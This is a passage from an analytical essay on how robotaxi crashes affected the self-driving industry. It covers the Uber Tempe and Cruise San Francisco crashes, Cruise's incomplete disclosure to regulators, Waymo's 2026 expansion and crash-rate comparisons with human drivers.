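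Volkswagen's chief executive, Oliver Blume, gave an even more commercial explanation. He said that "focus and speed count" in developing new technology and that the company wanted to develop it as cheaply as possible. Volkswagen was still pursuing Level 4 and expected customers in Hamburg to be able to book its self-driving vans in 2025.

### Two companies that did not sound cautious

After the crash, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, kept defending self-driving technology. "We believe in it," he told a transport forum in April 2018, according to FenderBender's *Uber CEO Believes Autonomous Vehicles Still Have Future* (2018). He predicted that self-driving cars would be safer once they had matured and would eventually be key to ending individual car ownership, but he would not say when testing might resume.

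Khosrowshahi could express complete faith in self-driving even as Uber's plan for an Arizona service that December collapsed, because he did not commit to a date. His statement is good evidence that Uber did not want to be seen giving up, but it is little help in judging when the company expected to have a product.

Tesla is a better counterexample because Musk gave a date. On 22 April 2019, he and other executives spent almost three hours presenting the company's self-driving technology, and Musk promised more than a million robotaxis by 2020. Reisinger (2019) concluded in *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event* that Tesla was "going all in". Musk's promise was the boldest of any executive's, and he made it thirteen months after the Tempe crash and two weeks after Hackett admitted that Ford had been too optimistic. By then, at least three Tesla customers had died on American roads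 while using Autopilot.

Tesla fell far short of the million robotaxis Musk promised at a 2019 event, a promise Condon (2025) misdates to January 2024. In 2020 Musk was still confident of completing the basic functions of Level 5 that year, and he made similar forecasts in later years. When Tesla opened a service in Austin in June 2025, it had 10 or 12 cars, according to Condon, and safety monitors rode in them. By December 2026 Tesla reported 10 million autonomous miles, although Kothari noted that the company had not made clear whether this included supervised driving.

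Tesla's record gives a rough idea of what might have happened without the caution that followed the Tempe crash. Tesla did not lower its public ambitions after the crash, yet it opened a robotaxi service almost five years after Waymo opened a driverless service to the public and more than three years after Cruise did. This suggests that the technology held companies back more than caution did.

Tesla is a weak test of the crash's effect. It had set itself a harder task by trying to build a car that could drive almost anywhere using cameras without lidar. It was also selling customers software on the promise that their cars would one day drive themselves, so lowering expectations would have cost it money. Still, Musk's example shows that the crash did not force anyone to sound cautious. Executives who did so in 2019 had other reasons, or chose to learn from Uber's experience.

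### Did the crash cause the caution or make it easier to admit?

One argument is that Uber's crash made companies cautious sooner by showing everyone the consequences of a mistake and leaving regulators and the public less willing to forgive another. Without it, companies might have kept racing each other until one of them had its own disaster. Templeton's account of Waymo supports this argument most directly, but Grant's forecast and Ammann's worry about losing public support also support it.

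The counterargument is that the delays already existed and the crash only made them easier to admit. The best support for this is Hackett's remarks in August 2017, followed by Ammann's warning that November that safety would decide the date. Grant's comment that companies now "don't have to be as aggressive" also supports it, because it implies that investors had pressured them to promise more than they wanted to.

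When Waymo, Ford, Cruise and Argo's owners postponed their plans, they cited riders' comfort, complexity, proof of safety and cost rather than the crash. This suggests that they didn't openly blame Uber for their own delays. It doesn't prove that the crash had no influence, since naming Tempe would have reminded customers that such cars could kill people. More likely, the crash lowered expectations across the industry, so a company that lowered its forecast no longer looked like the only one falling behind.

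The timing of the revisions is stronger evidence of whether the crash caused them. If it had, they should have clustered in the spring and summer of 2018. Instead, Waymo scaled back its launch in the last weeks before its deadline, and Cruise postponed five months before its own. A company with unfinished software would run out of time at those points regardless of what happened to its competitors. Ford is the exception, since Hackett lowered expectations two years or more before his deadline, but he had begun doing so before the crash.

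Forecasts from independent experts would be better evidence than company deadlines if the same people made them before and after March 2018 and specified the level of automation and the area. Without those details, a forecaster who switched from predicting Level 5 to predicting Level 4 could appear to have become more optimistic. Steven Shladover, a Berkeley engineer who had studied automated driving for 40 years, described Waymo's and Cruise's moves to remove their drivers in October 2020 as the next logical steps. A comment from a single date can't show whether his expectations had changed, or whether he would have expected those steps sooner if Herzberg had lived.

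## Later crashes and the robotaxi services of 2026

If the Tempe crash made the whole industry cautious, a comparable later crash should have had a similar effect. The closest match came on 2 October 2023, when a robotaxi from GM's Cruise ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. She survived with severe injuries, but Cruise's driverless service closed within weeks and never reopened.

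### The crash in San Francisco

The safety engineer Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from a legal report and a technical report that Cruise had commissioned. The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both cars accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman stepped into it against her signal.

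The pedestrian crossed the robotaxi's lane first. The software predicted that she would leave the lane before the car reached her, so the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph in the 2.6 seconds she spent there. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

Oncoming traffic then blocked the woman's way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her at about 22 mph. Its driver later fled. Cruise's software had predicted that the paths of the woman and the Nissan would meet, but it had not accounted for a possible collision between them. Less than a second after the impact, the software stopped tracking her reliably.

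The impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) in front of it. The technical report concluded that the car could still have avoided her by braking at once. The software sent the command to brake about half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after a collision. The software misclassified this one as a side impact, and the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body made a wheel slip, and the software stopped the car in response. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

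The Nissan's driver started the crash, but Cruise's software made it much worse. Like Uber's software in Tempe, it lost track of a person the car's sensors had already detected. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman thinks a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first contact too. That driver would have had to be watching the road, which Uber's safety driver in Tempe was not doing.

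### What Cruise left out

More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company spoke to regulators and the press. City officials saw the full video on 3 October, but journalists saw a version that ended at the moment of impact. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

California's motor vehicle department said that Cruise had not told it about the dragging either, and that it had found out from another agency. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles. Eleven employees who had helped brief regulators left, including the chief executive, who resigned, and the company then cut 24% of its workforce.

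The law firm that Cruise hired called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Koopman agreed that the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason the service had to close. That is probably right, but Cruise wanted its permits back and so had a reason to blame managers who had already left. Koopman also warned that the commissioned reports probably showed the company in the best possible light. California already had doubts about the cars before it questioned the company's honesty. It had asked Cruise to scale back in August 2023, after a robotaxi collided with a fire engine.

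GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, fourteen months after the October 2023 crash. It cited the time and money needed to expand the business, and growing competition. The crash had made both problems worse, because Cruise spent those months without a driverless service while Waymo kept growing. But GM might eventually have made the same decision without the crash, since Ford had given up on Argo AI two years earlier over a similar lack of profit, and Argo had not had a crash like this one.

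| | Tempe, March 2018 | San Francisco, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Pedestrian killed | Pedestrian severely injured |
| Technical failure | Software discarded her earlier positions and mispredicted her path | Software lost track of her, misread the impact and pulled over with her under the car |
| Company conduct | No formal safety plan and few checks on safety drivers | Incomplete disclosure to regulators and the press |
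| Regulator's action | Arizona suspended Uber's testing after eight days | California suspended Cruise's permits after 22 days |
| Company's fate | Nine-month halt, then transfer of the unit to Aurora in January 2021 | Service closed, 24% of jobs cut, GM funding ended in December 2024 |
| Effect on rivals | Three companies paused some tests, and large investments continued | Waymo kept operating, started in Austin and raised $5.6 billion in 2024 |

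Cruise suffered faster and larger consequences than Uber even though the victim of its crash survived, so the severity of the injury does not explain the difference. Timing explains some of it. Uber was testing an unfinished product, and its engineers could keep working while the cars were parked, whereas Cruise was already selling rides and lost the business it was trying to expand.

Each state acted against one company and let its competitors continue. The Cruise suspension removed Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. Waymo may still have become more careful about what it told regulators, but it kept expanding.

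### Crashes after which the service continued

Early on 26 July 2026, a car struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, crossed the double yellow lines and hit an oncoming Waymo robotaxi. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* takes this account from Waymo's crash report to NHTSA. The pedestrian, who had been pushing a cart across the street, was in critical condition, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Two people riding in the robotaxi also reported injuries.

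According to Waymo, the other driver was at fault and the robotaxi was in its own lane. Waymo had an interest in that conclusion, and the police were still investigating the cause at the time. California still approved a large expansion of Waymo's service about three weeks after the crash, and in September the company carried more passengers in the state than in any earlier month.

Few people would blame a robotaxi for a crash in which someone else hits it. Blame is harder to assign in a less serious crash in nearby Santa Monica. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo struck a 9-year-old who was crossing away from a crosswalk in a school zone, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo said the child stepped out from behind an SUV and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, according to KQED's *Waymo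 Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The child had minor injuries.

Herzberg had also crossed away from a crosswalk, and Uber's car hardly slowed before hitting her. If the speeds Waymo reported are right, braking removed almost 90% of the robotaxi's kinetic energy. It is still unclear whether the car should have been going more slowly before it braked. The speed limit was 25 mph, but when NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, it noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The NTSB's preliminary account, published that March, did not give a cause.

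Waymo's $16 billion funding round came around the same time as the Santa Monica crash, so it shows at most that the crash did not make investors withdraw.

In June 2026, Tesla settled a lawsuit over a 2023 Arizona crash that involved its Full Self-Driving software and killed a pedestrian (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). Despite its name, the software Tesla sold to car owners required a human driver to supervise it, so the law treats these crashes more like ordinary ones. The settlement did not establish how far the software was to blame. Tesla had opened its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025.

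### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest American operator. It opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

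Waymo says little about how many cars it has in each area. Bloomberg estimates, as cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), that it has more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Together, that is roughly two-thirds of a fleet of about 4,000. The Phoenix service covers about 350 square miles (more than 900 square kilometres), compared with a test area of about 60 square miles in late 2018.

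The best figures on robotaxi use come from California, which requires operators to report their trips. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. The company's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state from July to September, 18% more than in the previous quarter, but gave 3% fewer rides. They had no passenger aboard for 47.9% of those miles.

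The cars still need human help. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times that quarter, or about four times for every 100 rides. Unlike Uber's safety drivers in 2018, these staff are not sitting in the car ready to brake.

Other companies are harder to measure. Amazon's Zoox runs driverless cars in the United States, and Baidu runs them in China. Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles without a driver by late July 2026, according to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek article. Tesla's later figure of 10 million autonomous miles is so much higher that it probably includes supervised driving.

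Waymo has had safety problems as it has grown. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

In November, NHTSA began examining whether an earlier recall had stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reported that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had installed the new software across its fleet. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so crash statistics don't include these incidents, even though passing stopped school buses is a serious fault.

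### How often the cars crash

The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 in four areas. They read companies' reports to NHTSA and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Without that step, the comparison would be unfair to the robotaxis, because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported.

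Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million miles, while human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. A news report that December gave just over 200 million, probably from an older count. Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police records in the counties where its cars operate, then adjust it for the districts where the cars drive most. For injuries, they also add an estimate of unreported crashes.

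| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Period | 2021–2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Main measure by city | Crashes worth reporting to the police | Crashes with any injury |
| All areas | 68% lower | 82% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |
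| Atlanta | – | 87% lower |

When only injuries are counted, the two sources agree closely. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction at 81%. Waymo adjusts for unreported injuries by assuming that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, its estimate of the reduction would still be about 74%.

The Austin result in the IIHS study is very weak evidence because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers at the overall rate would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or fewer would have changed the result greatly.

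ABC15 reported in October 2026 that robotaxis in Phoenix had the lowest crash rate among major American cities and the widest lead over human drivers (Archer, 2026, *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*). This matches the IIHS results and may come from the same study, so it should not count as separate evidence. The injury reduction Waymo reports is smaller in Phoenix than in San Francisco, partly because the human injury rate it uses for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix, and a high human rate makes a large reduction easier to achieve.

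Even so, in both sources robotaxis have a much better safety record than human drivers in the Phoenix area, where Herzberg died. Over 92 million miles there, Waymo's cars had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 for human drivers. They had about one crash with a serious or fatal injury, compared with about nine expected for human drivers over the same distance.

The IIHS and Waymo comparisons both call for caution. They rely on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports and count many of the same miles, so they can't fully confirm each other. Neither covers freeways. IIHS could not calculate a rate for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

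The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that empty cars also lower the injury figures, because a crash involving one has fewer people who could be hurt. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the software drives better. The 68% reduction in all reportable crashes is a fairer test of the driving.

Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's robotaxis ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure suggests that the cars did not achieve their low crash rate by stopping abruptly and endangering the drivers behind them, a trade-off Uber had feared in 2018.

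KFYI's *Study Shows Robo Taxis Are More Dangerous In NYC* (2026), however, described a study by Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans that found robotaxis more dangerous than New York's human-driven cabs. KFYI linked the result to the small number of miles the robotaxis had driven. A few crashes over a short distance can produce a high rate by chance, as in Austin, so the study is weak evidence against the much larger ones.

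### Why deaths take so many more miles

None of these results shows how the cars' death rate compares with human drivers', because deaths are much rarer than injuries. The table shows how many crashes of each kind human drivers would have over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The first two rates are Waymo's estimates for human drivers where it operates. The last is the national death rate, which includes freeways, so the comparison is rough.

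| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Miles needed to expect 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 1,023 | 27 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 57 | 476 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 3 | 9.1 billion |

Chance typically moves a count of rare events up or down by about its square root. At the human rate, the expected number of injury crashes is 1,023, and chance would typically move it by about 32. A fleet with half that rate would have about 512, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. The expected number of deaths at the human rate is only 3, and chance would typically move it by about 1.7. Halving the death rate would lower the expected number to 1.5, but a fleet no safer than people could have about that few deaths through ordinary luck.

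In early 2026, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 9.1 billion miles would take more than 40 years, though a larger fleet would need much less time.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven the 270 million miles needed for 95% confidence, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. One death raises it to about 430 million. In August, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, police said (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so this death would probably count.

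Serious injuries are the best substitute for now. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with an expected 58 or so, so they are probably not more likely than human drivers to kill people. They could still be, because the cars all run similar software and one bad update could affect thousands of them at once. Their past mileage is little help in predicting the effect of a fault introduced later.

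### Lasting damage, or damage to one company?

Waymo grew after the Uber crash in Tempe and again after the Cruise crash in San Francisco. AAA's first survey after the Cruise crash found no rise in public fear of self-driving vehicles. Growth might have been faster without the crashes, but any damage they did to the industry was too small to stop its leading company.

The evidence better fits the view that a crash damages only the company at fault. Uber and Cruise each lost permission to operate after a crash, and within three years each had lost its self-driving programme. The suspensions are the strongest evidence, because officials were responding directly to the crashes and to how the companies had behaved. The loss of the programmes is much weaker evidence, because self-driving programmes were expensive enough to fail without a crash. Lyft sold its self-driving unit and Argo AI shut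 down, though neither had had a comparable crash.

If Uber's and Cruise's programmes each had an even chance of closing within three years for reasons unrelated to their crashes, both would have closed one time in four even if the crashes had made no difference, which is far too often to rule out coincidence.

Four or five cases are also too few to show what made a crash damaging, because they differ in at least as many ways that could explain it. Cruise concealed information and had a fleet in service, while Uber supervised its drivers badly and had only a test programme. The Santa Monica crash caused a minor injury, another driver apparently caused the Los Angeles crash, and a human was supposed to be supervising the Tesla in Arizona.

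A better test would be a death or very serious injury that Waymo's software clearly caused and that the company disclosed promptly and in full. A crash in Phoenix in November 2026 might come closer to that than the earlier crashes. It involved two Waymo cars and injured three people, one with life-threatening injuries, according to *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026). Police were investigating, and it was not yet clear who was at fault.
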